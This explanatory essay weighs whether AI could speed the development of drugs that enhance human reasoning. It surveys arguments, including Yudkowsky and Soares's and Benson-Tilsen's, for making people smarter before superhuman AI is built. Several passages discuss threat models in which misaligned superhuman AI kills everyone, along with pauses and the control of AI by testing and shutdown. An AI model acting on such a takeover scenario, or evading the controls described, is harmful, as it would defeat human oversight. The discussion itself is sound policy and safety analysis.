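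More intelligence can't replace measurements that nobody has made. Dattani gives the example of a small town in the French Alps with an unusual cluster of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Researchers interviewed residents about their jobs, habits and diets, and learned that all 13 patients had eaten a type of poisonous wild mushroom, while nobody in the comparison group had. An AI that had read every medical paper could not have found this link before someone interviewed the residents.

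However, better models can make some measurements easier. Many methods of measuring a cell's contents kill it, and *Transformer* argues that biologists therefore can't watch a cell change over time. Mahajan describes a way around this at Recursion, a drug company that takes vast numbers of pictures of cells. Its scientists used to stain the cells with dyes, which usually meant killing them first. They found that their AI models worked just as well with plain microscope images, so they can now follow living cells for weeks.

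### Why trials are scarcer than ideas

Mahajan works for Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to develop cancer treatments. He thinks researchers rarely lack interesting ideas at the start of drug development, but each one is enormously expensive to test. He is therefore more interested in AI that predicts which patients will respond to a drug than in AI that designs new molecules. About 95% of cancer drugs fail in trials, and he would count a drop to 70% as a success. The success rate would then rise from 5% to 30%, so companies would get six times as many drugs from the same number of candidates, even if no trial became shorter.

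Such predictions depend on human data, which Mahajan calls the hardest kind to gather. Companies that ran earlier trials often measured only one or two markers in each tissue sample and may have thrown the sample away. He admits it is "not obviously true" that this kind of AI has produced any benefit yet, though his employer is betting that it will.

The history of the drug xanomeline supports both sides. Dattani describes how researchers tested it against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s. It did little to slow patients' mental decline but unexpectedly reduced their hallucinations and delusions. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so its developers shelved it. Xanomeline acts on a type of receptor found in both the brain and the gut. Other researchers later combined it with trospium, which blocks its effects outside the brain. Regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in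 2024.

Scientists discovered the drug's real use by giving it to people, which fits Teslo's argument. But they took decades to find a suitable drug to combine it with, and an AI that had read the literature might have suggested one much sooner. Trefethen has high hopes for this kind of search because chemists already know how to make existing pills cheaply. The search also would not require anyone to understand how reasoning works, since researchers have often found useful drugs before they could explain them. To find an enhancer this way, though, an AI would need records that link the medicines people take to how well they think, and doctors seldom test the reasoning of healthy patients.

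### Objections from drug companies

Many heads of drug companies share these doubts. Xavier Martinez gathered their objections in a November 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which also ran in Mint as *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It*. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, recalled a technology leader telling him that AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years. "That's complete BS," he said. Vertex had used about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug.

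This is a striking result from someone with direct experience, but it is hard to interpret. In his published remarks, Leiden doesn't explain what Vertex asked the companies to do, when it asked them, or what counted as a working drug. If he meant an approved drug, hardly any company could have passed, because human trials and review alone take about 8.5 years. He also gives no comparison with human chemists working on the same data. At most, his account shows that the AI these companies used could not turn Vertex's data into a drug "by itself". He still considers AI a useful copilot for scientists. A test of existing tools is also weak evidence of what the much more capable AI in Amodei's forecast could do.

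Alex Devereson, who advises drug companies at the consulting firm McKinsey, said that current AI models struggle to predict the safety problems that arise when a drug acts on something other than its target. These problems cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of development. This weakness matters more for enhancers, because healthy people have less reason than patients to put up with side effects.

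Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, gave the most precise estimates. He sits on Anthropic's board, so his disagreement with Amodei is harder to dismiss as hostility to AI. In an interview for the Financial Times' *Novartis rejects AI industry hopes to cure cancer* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI will cure diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's in five to ten years. According to the Israeli news site ynet, he said scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, and that AI does better with code and language because people understand far more of those systems. The 5% is a figure of speech, since nobody can measure how much biologists have yet to discover.

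Narasimhan does expect AI to help. He thinks that within a decade it could cut the average development time for a drug from 12 years to 8 and raise the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials from 8% to 12%, both 1.5-fold improvements. Novartis already uses AI to save up to two of the four years it usually spends before human trials, so the rest of the gain would have to come from further savings there or from faster trials and review. He expects a larger speedup only if regulators become convinced that companies can predict how a drug will behave in the body. His colleague Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off the discovery stage but can't replace human safety trials, according to Fortune (2026).

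Drug executives have commercial interests too. Their companies have laboratories, trial networks and regulatory experience that would lose value if AI made drug development easy. Charl van Zyl, who runs the brain-drug company Lundbeck, told *The Business Times* there is "always that risk" of AI companies becoming competitors.

### Why it is hard to predict effects on reasoning

If an AI produced thousands of promising enhancers, researchers would still have to choose which to test in people. How well they chose would depend on the predictive validity of their screening tests, meaning how well the results predict a drug's effects in people. Jack Scannell, who studies why drug research has become less productive, and Jim Bosley showed in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that a small gain in predictive validity can be worth more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

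A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose every candidate has a true effect in people and a score on a laboratory test, both of which follow a bell curve, and researchers choose the candidate with the highest score. The chosen candidate's expected true effect equals its expected score multiplied by the correlation between scores and true effects. The table gives the result in standard deviations above the average candidate.

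| Correlation between the test and the effect in people | Best of 100 candidates | Best of 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing a hundred times as many candidates. If the correlation is zero, the top-scoring candidate is no better than one picked at random, however many molecules the AI designs.

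The correlation is probably low for human reasoning. Scientists can measure how quickly a mouse learns a maze or whether it recognises an object, but a drug may improve those results by making the animal more alert, less anxious or hungrier for the reward. No mouse test measures the ability to follow a long argument or notice a flaw in a plan. Even for Alzheimer's, where memory loss is central, Dattani and Trefethen doubt that mouse models reveal much. Mice live far shorter lives than people and have very different brains. Most laboratory strains are also inbred, which makes experiments easier to repeat but leaves researchers unsure whether the results apply to more varied animals, let alone to people.

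Researchers also lack a good way to improve the tests. They could trust the osteoporosis rat because drugs that worked in women also worked in the rat. No drug has a large, well-established effect on the reasoning of rested, healthy adults, so researchers have nothing to check a new animal or cell test for enhancers against.

Scannell and Bosley also suggest that good models fall out of use. Once researchers have used one to find effective drugs, companies lose interest in the disease, and the problems that remain are mostly those with poor models. This is another possible explanation for the empty osteoporosis pipeline, since companies may already have used the rat to find most of the drugs that doctors need. It would also explain why nobody has yet found a strong enhancer. An AI that searched harder with the same poor tests would have the same difficulty, so the prospects for compression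 depend on whether it could invent better tests.

### The reply from supporters of compression

Amodei's supporters say AI could shorten clinical trials. In the comments on Teslo's essay at Asimov Press, one reader objects that Teslo is thinking of drug-design programs, whereas Amodei describes a virtual biologist that could run the whole research programme. Such an AI might build accurate simulations, grow organs for testing or invent something that no human has thought of. The reader argues that if its tests were 100 times faster than clinical trials and predicted the result in people with 99% certainty, the trials might take only a couple of years. The reader adds that if every patient in a trial became perfectly healthy within months, few people would insist on 15 years of further study.

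Another commenter argues that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would have been no better at discovering drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The first reader replies that von Neumann helped invent the digital computer, which scientists have since used to discover many drugs. A great intellect may contribute most by giving other researchers a better tool, which is close to Amodei's own argument about major discoveries.

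Trefethen puts a similar case to Dattani on behalf of AI's advocates. An advanced AI might design a safe ultrasound device that measures brain activity from outside the skull, then specify 17 measurements in 12 monkeys that would answer the main questions. Dattani replies that someone would still have to obtain the monkeys and do the experiments. She also doubts that an AI could form such a precise plan from so little data. Experiments on 12 monkeys would add time to the plan, but far less than decades of ordinary research. The lack of data is a more serious problem, because an AI that starts with poor data may need many rounds of experiments before it can specify the right 17 measurements.

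Some faster tests already exist. According to pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, the biotech company Revalia Bio takes donated human organs that surgeons can't transplant and keeps them alive outside the body for a few days. Its scientists can take repeated samples and study human tissue without risk to a patient. Testing a drug on a liver this way could reveal that it is toxic, but no organ kept outside the body could show that a drug improves reasoning.

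Brain organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown from stem cells, come closer. Trefethen says researchers often keep them to a million neurons or fewer, partly because larger ones begin to resemble a brain and raise ethical questions. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. An organoid that could reason well enough to be useful for testing reasoning might also have experiences and interests of its own, which would make it hard to justify using it as laboratory equipment. A full simulation would raise the same problem and be close to the mind uploading that Amodei himself expects to take longer than five to ten years.

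Developers would also have to prove that a new test was reliable. To be 95% confident that it is right at least 99% of the time, they would need about 300 correct predictions in people in a row. Most of these would have to be for drugs that work, because a test that always predicted failure would be right for 93% of the drugs that enter Phase 1. For common diseases, developers could use the results of past trials, provided the AI had not seen them in training. There are not 300 successful enhancers to predict. Even showing 90% accuracy with the same confidence would take about 29 correct predictions in a row.

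For an enhancer that acts within hours, the best fast test may be to try it in people. Researchers could give a single dose to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measure their reasoning the same afternoon, without first finding an animal or a simulation that thinks like a person. Teslo wants more small, informative human studies of this kind, and an AI could use the results of each one to choose the next molecule. Every new molecule would still need animal safety tests before anyone took it. A treatment that slowly reshaped the brain could not be tested this quickly, because researchers would have to wait for the brain to change.

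## Should people be made smarter before superhuman AI is built?

Some writers on AI want people to be made smarter before anyone builds superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. The most ambitious hope is that enhanced people would solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue what people want even when it is far more capable than they are. A more modest hope is that they would make better decisions about AI, for example by agreeing on workable treaties. Some also hope that enhanced people could keep pace with AI and so remain useful.

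How much enhancement is needed depends on what it is meant to achieve. Strong amplification would bring people to the level of the smartest humans or beyond, while weak amplification would add a few IQ points. Weak amplification could still matter if many people used it. If everyone gained 3 points, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would almost double, because so many people are just below that line. But the smartest person alive would also gain only 3 points, which would not help with a problem that nobody alive today can solve.

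### Halt AI, then make people smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In 2023, soon after calling for a halt to large AI training runs, he told an interviewer that a sane world would shut AI development down and work on enhancing human intelligence. He considered enhancement a long shot and doubted that genetically engineered children would grow up in time. He would have exempted AI trained only on biology from the halt.

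Yudkowsky has since written a book with Nate Soares, the institute's president. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they now call enhancement the most promising option they know of for the period after a halt, though they want people to explore several others.

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who believed they were close to turning lead into gold. In science, an experiment usually exposes such mistakes eventually, and scientists can try again. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with superhuman AI to kill everyone, so researchers would have to be right the first time.

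Their model for this is Albert Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own biases and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal from If Anyone Builds It to biotech researchers and funders, calls this a modest improvement. It is modest only compared with a superhuman AI, and would be an enormous effect in a drug trial.

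Einstein is also an awkward example, since he spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. His intelligence did not protect him from overconfidence in his own ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people smarter than Einstein, but nobody has met such people, so nobody knows whether their judgement would improve along with their reasoning.

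Smarter people might also seize power or pursue bad ends. Yudkowsky and Soares take this worry seriously but think it can be managed. Enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and much the same emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI may share neither. The two would start with people who are already visibly altruistic, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

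Yudkowsky and Soares say more bluntly than most supporters of enhancement that the plan can't run alongside AI development, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment. Even if AI less capable than humans helped to create people well beyond Einstein's level, those people would probably lose a race against the AI industry. So for them, the length of the halt matters more than the speed of neuroscience. If the race continued, an enhancer in 2035 would be too late for their main purpose, but one in 2050 could be early enough if a halt lasted the rest of the century.

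They also argue that enhanced people might write better policies and treaties even if they couldn't solve alignment, and that faster progress in medicine and technology would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI. They don't say how much enhancement this would take.

### What strong amplification would require

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to human genetics, has written the most detailed case for strong amplification. His 2024 *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, published under the name tsvibt, surveys the possible routes. He calls the figures in its summary table "made-up numbers", and the estimates below are also his rough guesses.

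His goal is to create many people 7 SD above the mean, or an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is at least 6 SD above the mean, so a world of 8 billion people would have about eight of them and probably nobody at 7 SD. IQ tests can't measure such scores because test makers set their scales by testing ordinary samples of people, so the figure is best read as "well beyond anyone alive". He chose it because he expects alignment to involve philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the few decades available.

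| Method | Could it help today's adults? | Benson-Tilsen's estimate or main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or editing the genes of future children | No | More than 50 IQ points, but the children must grow up |
| Editing genes in adult brain cells | Yes | 2 to 3 SD (30 to 45 points) at the very best |
| Signalling molecules that make adult brain tissue more childlike | Yes | Some childhood learning windows may have closed for good |
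| Electrical links between brain areas or between people | Yes | Implants have under 10,000 connections, and linking areas of one brain probably needs over a million |
| Transplanting neurons | Yes | Needs over 100 million neurons and risky surgery |
| Running a copy of a brain as software | Not directly | Partial success could itself lead to dangerous AI |

Benson-Tilsen dismisses nootropics, the pills and supplements people take to think better, as "weaksauce". The signalling molecules on his list are the closest to a drug, and using them resembles Amodei's idea of returning the adult brain to a more plastic state. He admits he hasn't looked into them enough to know whether that approach makes sense.

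Algernon's law is a general reason to doubt easy gains. If a simple change made people smarter without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already. But some drawbacks matter less now because people no longer live as their ancestors did. For example, a brain that burned more energy would once have raised the risk of starvation, but most people in rich countries could now eat more. An enhancer is therefore more plausible if its developers can name a drawback that would have made our ancestors less likely to survive or reproduce but matters less today.

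He favours genetic methods because billions of living people provide the data. Researchers can compare people's genes with their test scores and combine thousands of small genetic effects into a single genetic score. The best genetic score in his survey explained about 12% of the variation in IQ. Its correlation with IQ is the square root of 12%, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. If embryologists could raise a future child's genetic score by 10 standard deviations, the expected gain in IQ would be about a third as large, or 3.3 standard deviations (about 50 points).

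That would take the child of average parents to an IQ of 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 already reaches. To reach 7 SD the same way, embryologists would need either a score that explained almost half of the variation or a far larger change in the genes. The calculation also assumes that thousands of genetic effects simply add up. One reader objects that scientists have seen only small effects in ordinary people, and can't assume that those effects would still add up, without side effects, in a genome unlike any that has existed.

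### Why he thinks smarter people would lower the risk

Benson-Tilsen gave his reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* in November 2025. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. One of his reasons relies on a thought experiment called the reversal test. Few people believe that making humanity less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help.

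The test is weaker than it looks because laws, schools and research institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could do harm. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection to his own argument in a later essay.

He also argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, just as healing a patient with a knife takes more knowledge than injuring them. A company could build a dangerous AI by trying things until something works, but a safe one may have to work the first time. Extra intelligence should therefore help people trying to make AI safe more than people merely trying to make it powerful. This depends on whether a shortage of ideas is holding safety back. Better ideas would help less if the main obstacle is that companies and governments don't want to slow down.

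Another argument is that millions of brilliant people could produce the cures and inventions that AI companies promise, so the companies would have a weaker excuse for taking risks. Benson-Tilsen expects this effect to be fairly small because many people build AI for money or status.

One of Benson-Tilsen's stated reasons is that Yudkowsky thinks enhancement would help, and the book's website recommends Benson-Tilsen's survey. Their agreement should therefore count for less than if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

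### What if AI arrives first?

The usual objection is that superhuman AI will arrive before any enhanced child grows up. In his *FAQ* (2026), Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods would be "almost totally useless" if superhuman AI comes within 15 years. He doubts anyone should be confident it will come that soon, because he thinks current AI mostly copies skills people have already demonstrated and has little ability to work out new ones.

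His main answer is a calculation that assumes a 5% chance each year that superhuman AI arrives, given that it has not arrived already. The chance that it has still not arrived is then 0.95^40, or about 13%, after 40 years and about 8% after 50. If enhanced people could end the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, the chance of disaster would fall by the difference, about 5 percentage points. With a 10% annual chance, ending the danger ten years earlier would reduce it by about 1 point, which he still considers well worth having.

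In the 10% case, superhuman AI has a 79% chance of arriving within 15 years, so his argument holds even if the confident forecasts he rejects are roughly right. But it assumes that the annual chance never rises and that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of ending the danger, the benefit would shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.1.

Under the same formula, faster methods have a large advantage. With a 10% annual chance, succeeding in year 10 instead of year 20 would lower the risk by 23 percentage points, while succeeding in year 40 instead of year 50 would lower it by only 1. An enhancer for adults could therefore be worth pursuing even if it were much less likely to work than a genetic method, provided it was strong enough to solve the problem.

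Benson-Tilsen agrees that a fast method for adults would be better and says he would probably switch to working on one if it had a Manhattan Project-scale budget. Without that, he thinks it could take decades. Nobody knows how to make adults much smarter, so researchers would first have to search for a method. Developing it might take years, and a volunteer might need months or years to learn to use a changed brain. Practice also improves test scores, which makes a real gain harder to detect. He adds that few patients need such treatments, so companies have less reason to pay for them, whereas the technology for choosing children's genes can also prevent disease.

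His account fits treatments that rebuild the brain better than it fits pills, because researchers can test a pill in an afternoon if it acts within hours. He accepts that drugs would be easier to distribute than surgery, but objects that their effects are too small.

Benson-Tilsen also points out that people who want a pause in AI development need a plan for using it. Governments can find and regulate huge data centres, but they can't easily stop theorists from having ideas, so a pause is likely to weaken over time. If the plan is to enhance people, getting enhancement a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. Supporters of a pause could accept this and still prefer to spend the time on alignment or on better methods of inspection. His case is strongest if, as he believes, people at today's level of ability can't solve alignment at all.

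### Build safe AI first

Others would build safe superhuman AI first. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, and that working on alignment directly is more promising. Once people have safe superhuman AI, it could develop enhancement faster and more safely than they could. On this view, enhancers would come after the AI transition, so when they arrived and how well they worked would not affect the chance of surviving it. The commenter would still fund some enhancement research in case AI takes longer than expected.

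A middle course is to use AI that is advanced but not yet out of control. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's survey suggested handing the problem to "a sufficiently advanced AI of the near future". Benson-Tilsen replied that this sounded like a proposal to do nothing, although he accepted that AI might help with parts of the research. A commenter on the post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* would ideally have a weakly superhuman AI help copy human brains into software. Because countries and companies compete, the commenter would settle for having the first company to build such an AI keep it from improving itself and give alignment researchers time to work with it. That also requires a pause, but a later one, when the company would have more to lose by stopping.

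Yudkowsky and Soares oppose giving alignment research to AI. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't solve would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Critics respond that Yudkowsky's own plan also hands the problem to a smarter successor, and that AI is easier to control than people are. Developers can run the same AI through thousands of tests and switch it off, which they can't do to a person. The two sides disagree about whether it is safer to trust a mind with familiar motives or one that its makers can inspect and restart.

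An AI's design for a cognitive enhancer is easier to check than its theory of alignment. Doctors can test a drug on volunteers and measure its benefits and side effects, but a theory of alignment may not get a real test until someone builds a superhuman AI. Someone could therefore distrust AI with alignment and still accept its help with neuroscience. Yudkowsky's exemption for AI trained only on biology follows similar reasoning.

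This middle course works only if AI becomes very useful to biologists well before it becomes dangerous. That is unlikely under Amodei's forecast, because the five to ten years of rapid progress he predicts begin only once powerful AI exists. An enhancer from that progress would come too late to help people decide whether to build such an AI, but it could still help them decide how much control to give it.

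### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

If enhancement makes everyone better at research, it will also help the people who build AI. In January 2026 Benson-Tilsen published *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a long list of ways strong amplification could make things worse. He assumes gains of 30 to 50 IQ points that are open to everybody. He wrote the list to test his own position. He says he doesn't believe many of the arguments as presented, but some give him "real pause".

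The simplest argument against enhancing people first is that it would speed up AI development as well as alignment research. Suppose researchers need 20 more years to build superhuman AI and 40 to solve alignment, and enhancement doubles the speed of both. They would then need 10 and 20 years, so the dangerous AI would still come first, and governments would have half as much time to prevent it. Governments would probably not work twice as fast. Benson-Tilsen thinks that regulation depends mostly on explaining the danger, changing minds and negotiating, and that extra intelligence speeds these up less than it speeds up research.

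He also gives reasons why alignment might gain less than research that makes AI more capable. Researchers who want a more capable AI can try many ideas at once, see which ones work and combine them. Alignment researchers often can't run the experiment they need, because the AI they worry about doesn't exist yet. They also have to understand why earlier approaches failed before they can contribute much, so extra people add less. He concludes that alignment gains most from a few extremely able people, while research on more capable AI also gains from many people becoming somewhat smarter.

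This matters more for drugs than for the methods Benson-Tilsen prefers. A pill that added a few IQ points would give the world many somewhat smarter people but no extremely able ones. If he is right, weak amplification could speed up dangerous AI without bringing a solution to alignment much closer. Well-paid AI researchers might also be among the pill's first users. The best reply is that a weak enhancer would also speed up AI research only slightly, and that better judgement among the people who decide what to build could outweigh any harm.

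Benson-Tilsen replies that sufficiently intelligent AI researchers would see the danger and stop. He admits that clever people can talk themselves into convenient beliefs, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes clearer to them. He adds that AI companies would find it harder to ignore warnings from large numbers of people who were obviously more able than their own staff. In his later essay, however, he observes that talented people keep joining the leading AI projects despite years of public warnings, which is evidence against his view. Today's researchers may not be intelligent enough for the effect to appear, but if so, his prediction can't be checked in advance.

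One commenter on the essay argued that intelligence seems to have little to do with choosing the right problem, because about 11 million people should have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. After a challenge, the commenter revised the figure to estimates between 1 million and 7.5 million. A bigger weakness is that the argument doesn't compare this group with everyone else. If only a tenth of AI safety researchers had an IQ above 145, people in that group would still be about 74 times as likely as the average person to do this work. But they are probably also far more likely than average to be building the most powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen called the commenter's point a good question and said that he still expected enhancement to be valuable, but that it would also be important to find ways to influence other traits.

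In this respect, he worries most about wisdom. He compares raising IQ without improving judgement to suddenly giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Developers will tend to enhance whatever they can measure, and they have IQ tests but no accepted test of wisdom. A drug company would have the same incentive, because it needs an endpoint that a trial can measure.

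Limiting enhancement to carefully chosen people would avoid some of these problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose people who are already visibly altruistic. Benson-Tilsen considers restricted access mostly unworkable and ethically troubling, and he fears it would cause conflict. A pill would be especially hard to restrict, since healthy students already use prescription stimulants.

### Keeping pace with AI, and who pays for it

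The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, gives a different reason for enhancement. It argues that enhancing human intelligence offers people a way to "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically", so that AI does not replace them. In 2026 it announced a grant round on "human self-enhancement and empowerment", worth an estimated $2 million to $4 million.

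The fund doesn't say how large an enhancement this would take. Matching AI would be harder than solving one difficult problem, because developers can improve an AI every few months and run many copies of it. Amodei expects powerful AI to run at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a treatment that doubled a person's output would leave that person far behind. A more realistic goal is for people to stay able to understand and supervise what AI does. Even a small gain might help for a while, but people would need further gains as AI improved.

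The round shows that at least one major funder now openly supports the idea. Applications closed in July, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November. The sum is about a tenth of the $20 million to $40 million that the fund expected to distribute across all its rounds in 2026, and it covers philosophical research as well as technical work. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's January essay guessed that strong genetic methods could be technically ready in five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion. The round would cover at most 2% of that, and less than 1% of the cost of a single Phase 3 osteoporosis trial.

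It may do even less for drugs. Benson-Tilsen, who helps recommend which projects receive money, has told applicants that he prefers projects that could lead to strong amplification of intelligence. He would consider a method with a smaller effect if it had a good chance of making people better at solving hard problems. A drug that only kept people awake, lifted their mood or raised their test scores would not qualify.

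## How much does AI speed up brain research so far?

Any plan for an enhancer depends on how fast researchers can find something worth testing. Amodei expects powerful AI to raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold. Results from today's weaker systems can't prove him right or wrong, but they show which stages of research AI speeds up first and which it has barely changed.

### Predicting results and analysing data

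Neuroscientists would save years if they knew which experiments would work before running them. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested whether language models could help. Its benchmark, BrainBench, presents two versions of the summary of a recent article in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Both give the same background and methods, but only one gives the real results. The experts picked the version they thought was real. For each model, the team counted the version to which it assigned the higher probability, word by word, as its choice, a measure explained in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024).

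The models were right about 81% of the time and the 171 neuroscientists about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both were right more often when they were more confident, so a scientist could give more weight to the models' confident predictions.

Later work showed that this skill doesn't require a very capable AI. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) describes small models with the old GPT-2 design, trained only on two decades of neuroscience papers. They matched or beat the experts, and models trained on the same papers with the text reversed did about as well. The models therefore seem to learn statistical patterns in neuroscience findings, which may or may not involve understanding the brain.

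Such patterns could still help a laboratory choose its experiments. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ideas would work, that skill on BrainBench carried over to sorting them, and that the scores followed a bell curve. With no selection, a laboratory would run about ten experiments per success, compared with seven if it followed the experts and four if it followed the models. That gain is useful but well short of tenfold. The estimate is also probably optimistic, because every BrainBench question comes from a study that a scientist had already thought of, designed and considered worth publishing.

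AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on a computer, can take on more of the work. *BrainPilot* (2026) presents a system of agents for brain science, which its developers tested on three neuroscience tasks from an outside benchmark. The tasks were to check whether software had correctly removed the skull from brain scans, convert a map of brain regions to a different resolution, and complete a tracking task involving the tiny worm *C. elegans*.

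With the better of two AI models, the system scored 1.00 on the skull check, 0.70 on the conversion and at most 0.09 on tracking the worm. Its run took 17 minutes and cost 8 cents. The other model failed the skull check until the developers gave the system background knowledge about the field. Each score comes from a single run, so a repeat could give different scores. The pattern is still plausible, because many laboratories check scans in much the same way, while tracking an animal takes more judgement about messy images.

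Some of the obstacles come mostly from a lack of suitable tools rather than a lack of intelligence. In a post that Anthropic published, Laura Luebbert describes asking several research agents to fetch sequence data from a public virus database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% once her team gave them a tool designed for that database. Brain data is spread across many laboratories and file formats, so neuroscientists may need to build many such tools before agents can use it well.

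Reports of time saved also depend on what they compare. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving the company's Claude model the raw files from two kinds of chemical test. Claude finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity of a compound at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but a chemist needs only 30 to 60 minutes of work per sample. Claude was therefore hundreds of times faster than the laboratory's turnaround, but at most about three times faster than a chemist doing the analysis. People waiting for the report do benefit from the larger gain, though a less busy chemist could provide much of it.

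### Mapping the brain's wiring

AI has made its clearest contribution to brain measurement in connectomics, the mapping of every connection between neurons. Scientists cut brain tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one image to the next. Tracing the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* by hand took more than a decade, and the map was published in 1986. Software did most of the tracing for the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which was published in 2024 and has about 140,000 neurons.

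Scientists and volunteers still had to correct the software's errors, spending roughly 33 person-years joining pieces it had wrongly separated and splitting cells it had merged. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, or 500 times as many, so the same amount of checking per neuron would take about 16,500 person-years. Better software can greatly reduce that work, but it has less effect on cutting and photographing the tissue, which depend on delicate handling and microscope time.

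A wiring map is also only a starting point for improving reasoning. Researchers have had the worm's map for four decades and still can't fully predict the worm's behaviour, partly because the map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how chemical signals change it. In 2025 a large team published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, together with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of its neurons. Combined maps like this are more useful for understanding how a circuit computes, but the recordings were made while a live animal watched a screen, and software can't shorten the viewing time.

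### From an AI-chosen target to patients

The search for drug molecules has sped up more visibly. One of the best-documented examples is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. It isn't a brain drug, but AI helped choose its target and design the molecule, and a cognitive enhancer would need both a target and a molecule.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes the early stages of rentosertib's development. Insilico used software to analyse biological data and identify the protein TNIK as a possible target. Other software generated molecules to block it, and scientists tested these in cells and animals. Getting from the target to a molecule worth preparing for human trials took about 18 months. Quartz reports that rentosertib reached human trials in less than two years,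 while companies usually need at least four or five.

This suggests that AI saved two years or more, though nobody ran the same project without AI for comparison. Companies also choose which projects to publicise, and they have little reason to pick ones that stalled.

After a first safety trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, while they continued their usual treatment. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium, and the review describes them as rare.

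The company's most striking result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo, but that larger trials still have to confirm the benefit. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a single patient who gained 500 millilitres would raise the group's average by about 28.

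In July 2026, Insilico Medicine announced a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). It plans to give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial will run at 47 centres in China, and its main endpoint is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity (Excélsior, *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*). The first patient took the drug in September. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

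That would mean approval in 2029 or 2030. Human testing of rentosertib began around the start of 2022, so trials and review would take about eight years, almost exactly the median for all drugs. AI saved time only before the first human dose. Diogo Rau, chief information and digital officer at the drug company Eli Lilly, told Quartz that AI is very good at finding new molecules but that trials "will still take years and years".

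### Brain drugs that began with AI

Rentosertib could still fail, as several brain drugs that AI helped to find already have. The table lists four prominent cases.

| Drug | Condition | What AI or machine learning did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped chemists design the molecule in under a year | Its developer dropped it after Phase 1 |
| Ulotaront | Schizophrenia | Compared its effects on mouse behaviour with those of known psychiatric drugs | Did well in Phase 2, then failed two Phase 3 trials in 2023 |
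| VRG50635 | ALS | Found the target in data from human tissue | Its developer dropped it in 2024 after patients showed no benefit |
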